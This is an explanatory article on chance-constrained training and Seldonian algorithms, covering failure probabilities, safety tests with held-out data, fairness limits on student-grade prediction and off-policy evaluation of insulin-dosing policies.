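# Chance constraints on AI training: limiting the probability that training returns a model that breaks a behavioural limit

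## Where the probability sits: the situation, the model or the training procedure

A chance constraint is a requirement that some condition hold with at least a stated probability. Planners have written such constraints since the 1950s and now use them for fuel stocks, power grids and investment portfolios, where guaranteeing that nothing ever goes wrong would be impossible or ruinously expensive. Chance constraints can also limit the behaviour of machine-learning models. A training procedure turns data into a model, and the data a developer collects depends partly on chance, so whether the model behaves acceptably does too. A chance constraint on training limits how often the procedure may return a model that breaks a stated behavioural limit, for example to at most 5% of runs.

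In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues developed this idea into a general framework for designing learning algorithms. They had circulated an earlier version as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). They call a procedure that satisfies such a constraint a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They also say that people often misunderstand which part of the constraint is random.

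Take a chatbot that answers medical questions for a hospital. It must only rarely give dangerous advice, and the hospital decides that "rarely" means at most one answer in a thousand. There are at least three requirements it could now write into the contract:

- This chatbot gives dangerous advice on at most 0.1% of the questions patients ask it.
- Given the test results, the hospital's evaluators are at least 95% confident that this chatbot keeps within 0.1%.
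- The developer's training procedure returns a chatbot that exceeds 0.1% in at most 5% of runs.

These three probabilities sound alike but measure different things. The 0.1% is a property of one finished chatbot, and the chance in it comes from which patient asks which question. This rate is ε, the situation violation probability. The evaluators' 95% confidence describes the evidence about a chatbot that already exists, and it varies with how much people know about that chatbot. The 5% of runs is a property of the training procedure, and the chance in it comes from the draw of the training and test data. This is δ, the procedure failure probability. The case for putting the constraint on the procedure rests mostly on the problems with the alternatives.

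### Heating oil and the classical chance constraint

In the oldest chance constraints, the probability is over situations. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and a colleague named Symonds were planning the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), they first modelled the problem as a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst winter an opponent could pick. This did not seem right to them, because it attributed "clairvoyant malevolence" to the weather. Company policy was to meet all demand, but the planners could find weather for which the company's resources would not suffice, and they learned that it had run short several times. So they wrote the policy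 as a rule that had to hold almost all of the time. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the approach as a general tool for planning over time under uncertainty.

Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, give the modern form. The planner chooses a decision x so as to

minimise cost(x) subject to Pr(x is safe in situation W) ≥ 1 − ε.

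Here W is the random situation (a cold winter, a failed generator) and ε is the tolerated risk, which cautious planners typically set at 0.05 or lower. "Safe" means x satisfies one or more inequalities, such as "stock is at least as large as demand". The constraint is called individual if the probability covers a single inequality, and joint if it covers several that must all hold at once.

An individual constraint can be very easy to handle if the planner knows the distribution of W. Suppose one depot's winter demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000. To meet demand with 95% probability, the planner needs to stock at least the 95th percentile of demand, about 116,450 barrels, which is an ordinary constraint with no probability in it.

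Now suppose there are ten depots, and an individual constraint gives each one a 95% chance of getting through the winter without a shortage. The chance that all ten do so is about 60% if demand at each depot is independent of the others, and only 50% if no two depots ever run short in the same winter. A joint constraint instead requires a 95% chance that none of the ten runs short. That is closer to what a major supplier of a national necessity wants, but it is harder to compute. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) showed that under certain restrictions a joint constraint reduces to an ordinary nonlinear problem with no randomness. In general, though, the set of allowed decisions is non-convex, meaning that a plan halfway between two acceptable plans may be unacceptable, and this rules out the most efficient optimisation methods.

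All of this assumes that the planner knows the distribution. The definition by Charnes and colleagues starts from random variables with a known joint distribution. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, observe that knowing the distribution "in practice is not always easy". The assumption is tolerable for heating oil, since there are long records of winter temperatures, but a planner has no realistic way to know the distribution of the questions that patients will type into a chatbot next year.

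The classical constraint is still useful in machine learning because it can define what an acceptable model is. Thomas and colleagues use the example of a neural network that controls a robot. There may be no network that avoids harming a human in every environment the robot could meet, but one can define the acceptable networks as those for which the probability of harm, over the random environment W, is small enough. The user cannot work out which networks these are, because that requires knowing the distribution of W. Operations researchers have ways to weaken this requirement. They can demand that the constraint hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, or they can replace the probability with a finite sample of situations, which is called scenario approximation. Thomas and colleagues object that these variants mostly need convex objectives and convex feasible sets, and that none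 they knew of could handle even their simple regression example.

### Two constraints that look right and fail

Let θ be a model and g(θ) be the amount of unwanted behaviour minus the amount the user tolerates. For the chatbot, g(θ) is its rate of dangerous answers minus 0.001. The behavioural limit is g(θ) ≤ 0, and a model with g(θ) > 0 is a violating model. Let S be the set of acceptable models.

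Thomas and colleagues reject asking a developer for the best-performing θ subject to Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 0.95, because for any particular model that probability is either 0 or 1. A chatbot has a definite rate of dangerous answers, perhaps 0.08% or 0.3%, even if nobody has measured it, and that rate is either within the limit or not. Replacing 0.95 with 0.5 or 0.999 would therefore admit exactly the same models. The constraint only requires the developer to choose θ from S, and the developer still doesn't know which models are in S.

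A reader may object that "95% probable" was meant as a degree of belief. The constraint would then require the belief that θ is acceptable, given the data D, to be at least 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues consider measuring this belief with likelihoods (how probable the observed data would be if the model were acceptable) or with bounds from concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average can stray from the true average. A Bayesian posterior could also be used, but it needs a prior as well. Thomas and colleagues raise two objections to this constraint. The first is that the set of admissible models changes with the data, even though the designer's goals presumably do not. This seems more like an oddity than a fatal flaw. The second objection is much more serious and concerns what happens when a search runs over many models.

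If a developer has 1,000 candidate chatbots that all violate the limit, and a test that wrongly clears a violating model 5% of the time, about 50 candidates will pass by luck. The developer can truthfully report that each of them passed a test with an error rate of only 5%. The search then returns the best performer among the 50. If the tests are independent, this procedure returns a violating chatbot almost every time, even though every model it admitted passed at the required confidence level.

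The general bound comes from Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. If the search can choose among |Θ| models, and each violating one slips through with probability δ, the probability of returning a violating model can be as large as

min(1, δ|Θ|).

At δ = 5%, the bound is 10% for two models and 50% for ten. For twenty or more models it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The number of neural networks that a training run could in principle return is far larger than twenty.

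This worst case matters because a behavioural limit is mostly worth imposing where it conflicts with performance. If nearly all candidates were acceptable, or if the best performers were also the safest, the search would usually find an acceptable model. In the synthetic hiring example that Thomas and colleagues use, the line that best predicts applicants' aptitude from their résumés overrates one group relative to the other by 0.67 points on average, on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, and more data would not help. When the objective rewards violating the limit in this way, a search for the best performer will favour violating models that passed the test by chance. A developer with a short list of candidates could compensate by running each test at δ divided by the number of candidates, which makes each test stricter, but this correction is not available with continuous weights because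 there is no finite list of candidates.

### Constraining the procedure

The way out that Thomas and colleagues propose is to stop asking about θ and to ask about what comes out of training. Let a be the whole training procedure, including any final test, and let a(D) be the model it returns on data D. The data are random, so a(D) is random too, and now the probability has content. The problem becomes

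maximise f(a) over procedures a, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The function f measures how useful the procedure is, for instance by the expected accuracy of the models it returns. In ordinary machine learning, the algorithm solves the optimisation problem by finding a good model, whereas here the designer solves it by finding a good algorithm. The designer has to meet the constraint before the user's data exist. The user then supplies g and δ, without needing to know the value of g for any model.

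In the example of the thousand chatbots, a developer under the belief constraint could test all of them, keep a lucky one and still comply. The constraint on the procedure prevents this because it also covers the selection step. Testing all thousand and keeping the best that passes is now the procedure a, which fails the constraint because it returns a violating model nearly every time. One way to satisfy the constraint is to choose a single candidate using part of the data and test it on the rest.

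If the entire data set were collected afresh many times and the procedure run on each one, at most roughly 5% of the resulting models would violate the limit. Random seeds would vary between runs too, and the UMass group's tutorial on the framework includes any random numbers the algorithm needs in D. The 5% describes this series of runs, not the chatbot that the hospital installs, which either exceeds 0.1% or doesn't. Confidence intervals have the same feature, and people misread them in the same way.

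With several limits, the constraint as written applies to each one separately, so the probability of breaking at least one can be higher than the probability allowed for each. If a developer promises with 95% probability that a model will not exceed the limit on dangerous advice, and separately with 95% probability that it will not leak patient records, the probability that it respects both limits could be as low as 90%. Thomas and colleagues handle joint requirements by combining them into one function, which equals 0 if the model respects both limits and 1 if it breaks either.

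Finding the best possible procedure is generally intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the probability constraint but only has to aim for a good score on f. An algorithm that relies on approximate statistics, such as Student's t-test on data that are not quite normal, is called quasi-Seldonian, and the 5% limit then holds only approximately. The framework covers only behaviour that somebody has defined, so if nobody wrote a g for some kind of harm, no δ applies to it.

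Searching over functions of random data was already part of the classical theory. Charnes and colleagues looked for decision rules x(b), which map observed random quantities b to a decision, much as the training procedure a maps the data D to a model. But their planner knows the distribution of b and can in principle calculate the probability that a rule satisfies the constraint. The designer of a training procedure doesn't know the distribution of the data, and has to use the data both to build the model and as the only evidence about the world in which it will operate.

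### Two probabilities in one sentence

The rate ε and the failure probability δ can appear together, and in practice they often should. For the chatbot: with probability 95% over the data, the returned model gives dangerous advice on at most 0.1% of questions. In symbols,

Pr over D [ Pr over W ( a(D) gives dangerous advice in situation W ) ≤ 0.001 ] ≥ 0.95.

Read it from the inside. Hold the data fixed, so that there is one particular chatbot, and let only the patients' questions vary. That gives the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers, which is a plain number. Then let the data vary, and ask how often that number comes out at 0.001 or less. Thomas and colleagues give a medical case of the same shape: a network that classifies tumours must call a malignant tumour benign with probability at most 0.1%, and the training procedure must return a network with this property with probability at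 least 1 − δ. (Their text says "false positives" at one point where it clearly means false negatives.)

A small δ cannot make up for a loose ε, because the two limit different things. Averaged over both the data and the questions, the constraint guarantees only that patients' risk of dangerous advice is below ε + δ, which here is 5.1%, not 0.1%. The bound is this high because the constraint does not limit how bad the model is in the 5% of runs that may fail, where it might err on 0.2% of questions or on 40%. Somebody who cares about catastrophically bad models, and not only about models slightly over the limit, would need a smaller δ or a second constraint with a higher threshold.

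Some behavioural limits contain no ε. For example, g could be an average harm score minus a tolerance τ, or the gap in average error between two groups of people minus τ. In those cases δ is the only tolerated probability in the statement.

The same double probability appeared in learning theory and operations research before 2017. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, an algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ over its sample ("probably"), return a predictor whose error is at most ε ("approximately correct"). Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantee as similar in spirit. The main difference is that PAC results usually concern overall prediction error, while their Seldonian framework lets the user choose what to measure. In operations research, Nemirovski and Shapiro ask how many sampled situations a planner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting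 decision satisfies its chance constraint. The Seldonian framework is more general because it does not require a convex problem and lets users limit whatever they can estimate from data.

### No Solution Found

Sometimes a developer has too little data to show that any model meets the limit. Fifty recorded conversations, for example, are not enough to show that a chatbot errs less than once in a thousand answers. A procedure that must return a model anyway cannot be expected to satisfy the constraint, so Thomas and colleagues also allow it to return No Solution Found. Formally, they add this to the set of possible outputs and set g(No Solution Found) ≤ 0, so that it never counts as a violation. The 2017 preprint reverses this inequality, which would make every such output a violation, but the supplement to the 2019 paper gives it correctly.

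If training returns No Solution Found, the hospital keeps its current arrangement, perhaps a nurse on the telephone. This is acceptable when the new model was meant to improve on something already in place. Thomas and colleagues concede that some applications force a decision, and that their formulation may not be viable in those cases.

A procedure that outputs No Solution Found on every data set is useless, but it satisfies the constraint for any δ, even δ = 0, because it never returns a violating model. A sensible objective f gives this procedure a low score, and the designer should look for a procedure that returns models more often. Since the constraint alone does not rule out the useless procedure, anyone quoting a δ should also say how often their procedure returns a model.

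Because δ limits the share of all runs that return a violating model, including runs that deliver nothing, the share of violations among delivered models can be much higher than δ. Suppose the developer's method for choosing candidates is so poor that every candidate violates the behavioural limit, and the final test wrongly clears 5% of them. Then 95% of runs output No Solution Found and 5% output a violating chatbot. The constraint holds with δ = 5%, but every chatbot the developer delivers violates the limit. In general, the share of violations among delivered models can be as high as δ divided by the probability that the procedure delivers a model. A hospital that sees only the delivered chatbots will care about this share, and it cannot compute it from δ alone.

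### How much a clean record proves

The simplest final test is to ask the chatbot n questions and look for dangerous answers. If there are none, the true rate of dangerous answers is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Doctors use the same rule for rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the formula to Hanley, recommend it for n above 30, and urge surgeons to remember it when they read reports of zero complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators rely on it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

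Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact version. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the p at which this equals 0.05. Any larger failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so that p is the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

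The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. For n = 30 the exact limit is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%. A small sample with no failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer lasting hearing loss. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the investigators can conclude little more than that the rate under the new treatment is below 31%, with 90% confidence.

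Applying the rule to the chatbot gives a complete Seldonian procedure. The developer trains one chatbot, tests it on 2,995 fresh questions, and returns it if none of the answers is dangerous. Otherwise the procedure outputs No Solution Found. A chatbot whose true rate of dangerous answers is above 0.1% passes with probability below 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, which is just under 5%, so the guarantee holds at δ = 5% however the chatbot was trained. The guarantee requires that the questions are independent draws from the ones patients will really ask, that the graders catch every dangerous answer, and that the developer fixed the chatbot before anyone looked at the test.

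The number of questions needed depends on which probability the hospital tightens. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises it from 2,995 to 4,603, while lowering ε from 0.1% to 0.01% instead raises it to about 30,000. Chatbots that meet the hospital's limit can also fail, because a single dangerous answer is enough to reject them. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.05%, half of what the hospital allows, passes the 2,995-question test only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.01% fails about one time in four.

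## Predicting student grades without a gender gap

The hospital in the previous section trained its chatbot first and checked the behavioural limit afterwards. This order works if ordinary training tends to produce acceptable models. Where the limit conflicts with accuracy, a developer who works this way will get No Solution Found almost every time, however much data they collect. The hiring example from that section has such a conflict and is simple enough to work out by hand. Thomas and colleagues test their procedure on it and then on real students' grades.

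### Why more data does not close the gap

An employer wants to predict applicants' aptitude y from a résumé score x. Half the applicants belong to group A, where aptitude follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other half belong to group B, where the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is the same. The résumé score equals true aptitude plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The employer fits a line to the records of 1,000 past applicants by least squares, which minimises the average squared error. Neither group is a minority, the records are unbiased, and the line doesn't use applicants' group.

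With unlimited data, the slope of the line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Aptitude across both groups has variance 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 1 from the distance between the group means. Noise adds another 1, so x has variance 3, while the covariance is 2. The line is therefore ŷ = 2x/3. Because résumés are noisy, least squares pulls every prediction towards the overall average of 0, and this hurts the group above the average and helps the group below it. Members of A have a mean aptitude of 1 and a mean prediction of 2/3. For members of B the figures are −1 and −2/3. The gap in mean error is

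(2/3 − 1) − (−2/3 + 1) = −2/3 ≈ −0.67.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that no curve of any shape predicts better than 2x/3, but their derivation wrongly treats the two groups together as one normal distribution. The best curve is x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2). Its gap is about −0.65, so they are still right that the most accurate predictor has a large gap and that more data only brings the employer closer to that predictor.

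For a line with slope s, the gap is 2(s − 1) and the mean squared error is 3s² − 4s + 2. Least squares picks s = 2/3, with an error of 0.67. If the employer tolerates a gap of 0.1, the slope has to rise to 0.95, which raises the error to 0.91. No training method can find a line that meets this limit with a lower error.

The usual remedy is to minimise the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the size of the gap, where the weight λ sets how much the gap matters. But λ is hard to choose. In simulations by Thomas and colleagues, the average gap fell to 0.1 at a λ of about 4.9, but the formula they print gives a λ of only 0.85 for unlimited data. Penalising the square of the gap instead would require a λ of 4.25. So the right weight depends heavily on how the penalty is written, and it also depends on the distribution of applicants. Thomas and colleagues could find it because they had invented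 the distribution and could generate as many training sets as they liked, which an employer with 1,000 records can't do.

A tolerance is much easier to choose than a penalty's weight, because it is in units of aptitude and an employer can decide that 0.1 is acceptable before seeing any data. Even with the right weight, a penalty also guarantees nothing about a particular model, because a line may have no gap among the 1,000 people in the records but a large one among next year's applicants.

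### One candidate, tested once

The procedure that Thomas and colleagues propose takes a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ, and has four steps:

1. Split the data at random, 20% for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. Using only the first part, choose the most accurate model that looks likely to pass the test. This is the candidate model.
3. Using only the second part, compute an upper bound on the size of the candidate's gap that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
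4. Return the candidate if the bound is no larger than τ. Otherwise output No Solution Found.

The second step, the search for a model, determines how useful the procedure is. To predict whether a model will pass, the search measures the model's gap on the selection data and adds the margin that the safety test will later add. This prediction is too optimistic where accuracy and the limit conflict, because the search finds models whose gap is small in the selection data by luck. The search therefore doubles the margin, which the group's own tutorial, University of Massachusetts' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, calls "a hack". Models predicted to fail receive a score worse than any possible squared error, and the score gets worse the further they are from passing, so the search can move towards passing models even if it starts far from any.

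In the third step, the procedure pairs each member of A in the test data with a member of B and subtracts one prediction error from the other. The average of these differences estimates the gap. Because the gap could be too large in either direction, the procedure computes a bound for each direction at δ/2.

The proof that this satisfies the chance constraint is short. Hold the selection data fixed, along with any random seeds. The candidate θ is then one particular model, and the test data are a fresh sample that had no influence on it. There are two cases:

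- If g(θ) ≤ 0, the procedure cannot return a violating model, whatever the test finds.
- If g(θ) > 0, the candidate passes only if the upper bound comes out below the true gap. By the definition of a bound with confidence 1 − δ, this happens with probability at most δ.

This is true for every possible set of selection data, so it is true on average over all of them:

Pr(return a violating model) ≤ δ × Pr(the candidate violates the limit) ≤ δ.

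The argument holds however the candidate was found, whether by a neural network, by a penalty with a badly chosen λ or by guessing. The middle expression also explains why the observed failure rate is often far below δ: a good search rarely proposes a violating candidate.

The proof requires the test data to be a fresh sample, so it fails if they influence the choice of candidate. Suppose an analyst looks at the test set, notices which women the model underrates, and adjusts the weights until the gap disappears there. Given the adjusted model, the test data are no longer a random draw, and the bound can be too low far more than 5% of the time. Retraining after a failed test and testing again on the same data causes the same problem more gradually.

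Because the procedure accepts any candidate for testing, a company could also submit a model it bought from somebody else, but the procedure could then only accept or reject that model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this limitation of Seldonian algorithms, which can certify the models they return but cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained.

### The cost of a bound that always holds

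The safety test needs a bound on a true average, given a sample. Hoeffding's inequality provides one that holds for any distribution, provided that the samples are independent and each lies in an interval of known width b. With m samples and confidence 1 − δ, the true average is at most the sample average plus

b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039 at m = 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times the data, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000 samples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) at the same margin takes only 2.3 times the data. The width b has to describe the quantity being averaged. If a single prediction error can fall anywhere in an interval of width 1, the difference between two people's errors has a width of 2, and the employer needs four times as many pairs for the same margin.

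Hoeffding's bound is wide because it has to allow for the worst distribution on the interval, with half the samples at one end and half at the other. Most data are much less spread out. Student's t-test uses the spread that the sample actually shows. Its margin is

t σ̂ / √m,

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and t is about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 0.05. If σ̂ is 0.2, the margin at m = 1,000 is 0.010, and a little over 1,000 samples now achieve what required 15,000 under Hoeffding's inequality.

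The saving comes from assuming that the sample average is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes this approximately true in large samples, but it is almost never exactly true, so the t-test version is only quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues warn designers against calling such a procedure Seldonian by declaring that it is only for normally distributed data, when its users will have no such data. They defend the t-test on the grounds that scientists use it routinely, including in high-risk medical research.

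The assumption is nearly harmless when averaging thousands of moderate prediction errors, but it can cause serious errors when the harm is rare. Suppose a model harms one person in 500, the limit is one in 1,000, and the developer tests the model on 200 people. There is a 67% chance that the sample contains no harm. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the violating model passes. The user asked for this to happen at most 5% of the time. The rule of three from the previous section would have given an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of harm, so the model would have failed.

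In the hiring example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Thomas and colleagues ran both versions 200 times at each of several sample sizes. The Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a line in more than half of its runs, and it never returned one that broke the limit. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its failure rate also stayed below 5%. Few employers have records on 300,000 applicants, so they often have to choose between an approximate guarantee and no guarantee.

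### 43,303 students

The real data cover 43,303 students at a Brazilian university and include their scores on nine entrance exams, their sex, and their grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Thomas and colleagues predicted GPA from the exam scores and asked for a gap in mean error between women and men of at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05.

Three standard methods all underrated women relative to men by more than a quarter of a grade point. The gap was −0.28 for linear regression and −0.27 for both a small neural network and a random forest. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap was still −0.26, and with a weight of 1 it shrank to −0.04. The t-test version of the Seldonian procedure produced a gap of 0.03 and returned a model every time. When Thomas and colleagues added the penalty to the procedure's own search with a weight of 0.1, which had barely reduced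 the gap by itself, the gap was again 0.03. A poorly chosen weight therefore does less harm when the penalty is combined with a safety test.

The models' only inputs are exam scores, but they can still close a gap between the sexes. For a linear model, the gap in mean error equals the difference between women's and men's mean predictions minus the difference between their mean grades. Women earned better grades than the standard models predicted from their exam scores. The procedure closes the gap by reweighting the nine exams so that the difference in mean predictions matches the difference in mean grades. This also changes how the model ranks students within each sex, and overall accuracy falls slightly. Thomas and colleagues warn against reading their chart as showing better predictions for everyone.

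This experiment is good evidence that the gap exists and that the procedure can close it, but weak evidence about δ, the limit on how often training goes wrong. Testing that limit requires many different data sets. In this experiment, each run left out one student, trained on the other 43,302 and predicted the missing grade, and this was repeated for every student. Any two of the training sets have 43,301 students in common, so the 43,303 runs are close to being a single run.

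### Five definitions of fairness

The second experiment on grades does vary the data. The task is now to predict whether a student's GPA will be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues imposed five definitions of fairness from the research literature, one at a time, each with δ = 0.05.

| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | The smaller share is at least 80% of the larger |
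| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of successful students whom the model wrongly expects to fall short | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuccessful students whom the model wrongly expects to succeed | Difference of 0.2 |
| Equalised odds | Both of these error rates | The two differences add up to 0.35 |

For each definition and sample size, the researchers drew 250 training sets from the student records and tested the resulting models for fairness on students outside the training set. They recorded each model's accuracy, how often each method returned a model, and how often the model broke the limit. For comparison, they also tested several standard classifiers and two methods built for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn is a Microsoft library that trains classifiers under fairness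 constraints. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between sex and the model's predictions.

The Hoeffding and t-test versions both kept their failure rates below 5% for all five definitions at every sample size. The standard classifiers usually broke the limits, whatever the amount of data. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints did better, but each broke at least one limit, and on small samples they often broke even the ones they were designed for. The trade-off was that, when data were scarce, the Seldonian procedures often returned No Solution Found and were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, they nearly always returned a model, with accuracy comparable to the best alternatives.

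The comparison is a little unfair to the competitors. The version of Fairlearn that Thomas and colleagues used could directly enforce only two of the five definitions, so they had it enforce equalised odds in place of the others. Neither fairness method guarantees a particular failure rate on new people, and both always return a model, while a Seldonian procedure on a tiny sample keeps its failure rate low mostly by returning no model. The competitors lack the safety test, but a developer could add one. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm.

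Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* describes a later rerun of the experiment by the same group, using its own software. A newer version of Fairlearn came close to the best achievable accuracy with almost any amount of data, which removes one of its weaknesses in the original comparison. It still broke the limits, and for disparate impact it did so with high probability at most sample sizes. The t-test procedure needed the most data and never broke a limit. But the rerun used only 50 training sets per sample size. A procedure with a true failure rate of nearly 6% could plausibly produce no failures in 50 runs, so the results at any one sample size cannot confirm that the failure rate is within a δ of 5%. The rerun also loosened the tolerance for demographic parity from 0.15 to 0.2.

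No independent group seems to have published a replication of the grade experiments, but other researchers have adapted the method. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Its procedure tests every policy on a list and returns the best of those that pass, so the designer has to divide δ among the policies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the method's split between selection data and test data to language models.

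*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, including Thomas, 2025) is the closest successor to the grade experiments. In its setting, a company converts personal data into a compressed form, called a representation, which other companies use to make predictions. The limit is that no prediction from the representation may favour one group by more than a set amount. Nobody can test every possible prediction, so the procedure trains an adversary to guess people's group from the representation and uses a t-test on held-out data to bound how well the adversary does. On three data sets, each of six rival methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately than this one.

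The guarantee by Luo and colleagues assumes the best possible adversary. In practice the adversary is a trained model, and a mediocre one will find a small gap where a better one would have found a large gap. More held-out data does not help, because it only measures the mediocre adversary's gap more precisely.

### What the user still has to decide

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework shifts the burden of ensuring good behaviour from the user of an algorithm to its designer. The group's overview page, University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety*, argues that when a system misbehaves, researchers should ask how they could have designed it to let the user prevent the misbehaviour, rather than what the user did wrong. The claim holds up well for the penalty weight, because an admissions officer who wants a gap of at most 0.05 can specify that limit directly instead of choosing a penalty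 weight.

The officer still has to write down g. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues (2023), in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software meant to make this easy. Users can assemble a limit from blocks on a screen. To keep the rates of positive predictions for men and women within 0.15 of each other, the finished expression is

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0,

where PR stands for positive rate. The user adds a δ, and the software does the rest.

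This is convenient for someone who already knows that they want demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.15. Hoag and colleagues intend doctors, lawyers and hiring managers to define the limits, but the users they report are six groups of computer science graduate students. Student competitions produced further examples, such as Lacy's *Example: Fairness for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction*, which aims for predictions that are fair to women before and after menopause. These examples show that people with some programming training can run the software, but they don't test whether a doctor would write the limit she actually cares about.

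Some limits are hard to write down. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess robot that broke a child's finger. Anyone can see that this should not happen, but few people could express it as an inequality about the robot's movements. Even in face recognition, where error rates are easy to count, the best fairness metrics are not yet clear, according to Seldonian Toolkit's *Example: Gender bias in facial recognition*.

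The choice of formula can matter more than δ. In the hiring example, an employer might want the two groups to have equal mean errors or equal mean predictions. True aptitude differs by 2 points between the groups, so if a model's mean predictions for them are within 0.1, its mean errors must differ by at least 1.9. An employer who asks for both will almost always get No Solution Found. That is the right output, but the employer can't tell from it whether the demands conflict or whether more data would help. Thomas and colleagues list this as an open problem.

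A limit on an average also permits much that the user might object to. Suppose a model underrates the strongest women by 0.3 grade points, overrates an equal number of weaker women by 0.3, and makes no such errors for men. The gap in mean error between men and women is zero, so the model passes. If the university uses the predictions to admit only the top applicants, it will turn away women who deserved a place. No δ limits the probability of this harm, because the user's definition of unfairness to women left it out.

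Finally, a limit can do harm even when it is exactly what the user intended. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which Thomas also co-authored, reports that models satisfying standard definitions such as demographic parity can leave disadvantaged groups worse off in the long run. For instance, a bank that equalises its approval rates may lend to people who later default and lose their credit rating. The paper proposes putting the long-term outcome itself into g, but the bank then needs records of what happened to its borrowers years after each decision.

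## Changing an insulin dose only when the data support it

A university can test a new grade predictor by comparing what it would have predicted for last year's students with the grades they earned, because a prediction does not change the grade. This test doesn't work for a model whose output affects the outcome, such as a calculator that recommends an insulin dose before each meal to a person with type 1 diabetes. Suppose a developer proposes a new version that would have recommended less insulin at yesterday's lunch. Yesterday's record contains the blood sugar that followed the larger dose, but not what would have followed the smaller one.

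In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, a model of this kind is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Testing the new policy on patients is risky because too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma and death. The developer therefore has to judge the new policy from records collected under the old one, which is known as off-policy evaluation.

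### Reweighting old records

The usual method is importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight. The weight is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

Suppose the old policy recommends a full dose at 80% of lunches and a reduced dose at 20%, at random, and the new policy reverses these proportions. The developer has records of 1,000 lunches under the old policy:

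| Dose | Lunches | Episodes of low blood sugar | Weight | Weighted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 800 | 80 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 20 |
| Reduced | 200 | 10 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 40 |

The weighted episodes add up to 60, so the estimated rate under the new policy is 6%, compared with 9% under the old one. On average over many data sets, this estimate equals the true rate. The method requires the developer to know the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take. If the old policy had never recommended a reduced dose, the records would contain no information about reduced doses.

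The drawback is variance, because each episode after a reduced dose counts four times. Four extra such episodes by chance would raise the estimate from 6% to 7.6%. The average squared weight, here 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, indicates how much the weighting increases the variance. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 records give about as much information as 1,000 / 3.25, or roughly 300, records from the new policy itself. A smaller change, from 80/20 to 70/30, has an average squared weight of only 1.06, so the same records would be equivalent to about 940.

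If the policy makes several decisions before the outcome is known, the weights multiply. With independent decisions like the one above, the average squared weight is 34 for three meals and about 130,000 for ten. The new policy would recommend the reduced dose ten times in a row in 11% of cases, but the old policy would do so in about one case in ten million, so the developer will probably never see a record of it. Even changing the policy from 80/20 to 70/30 gives an average squared weight of about 430 after a hundred decisions.

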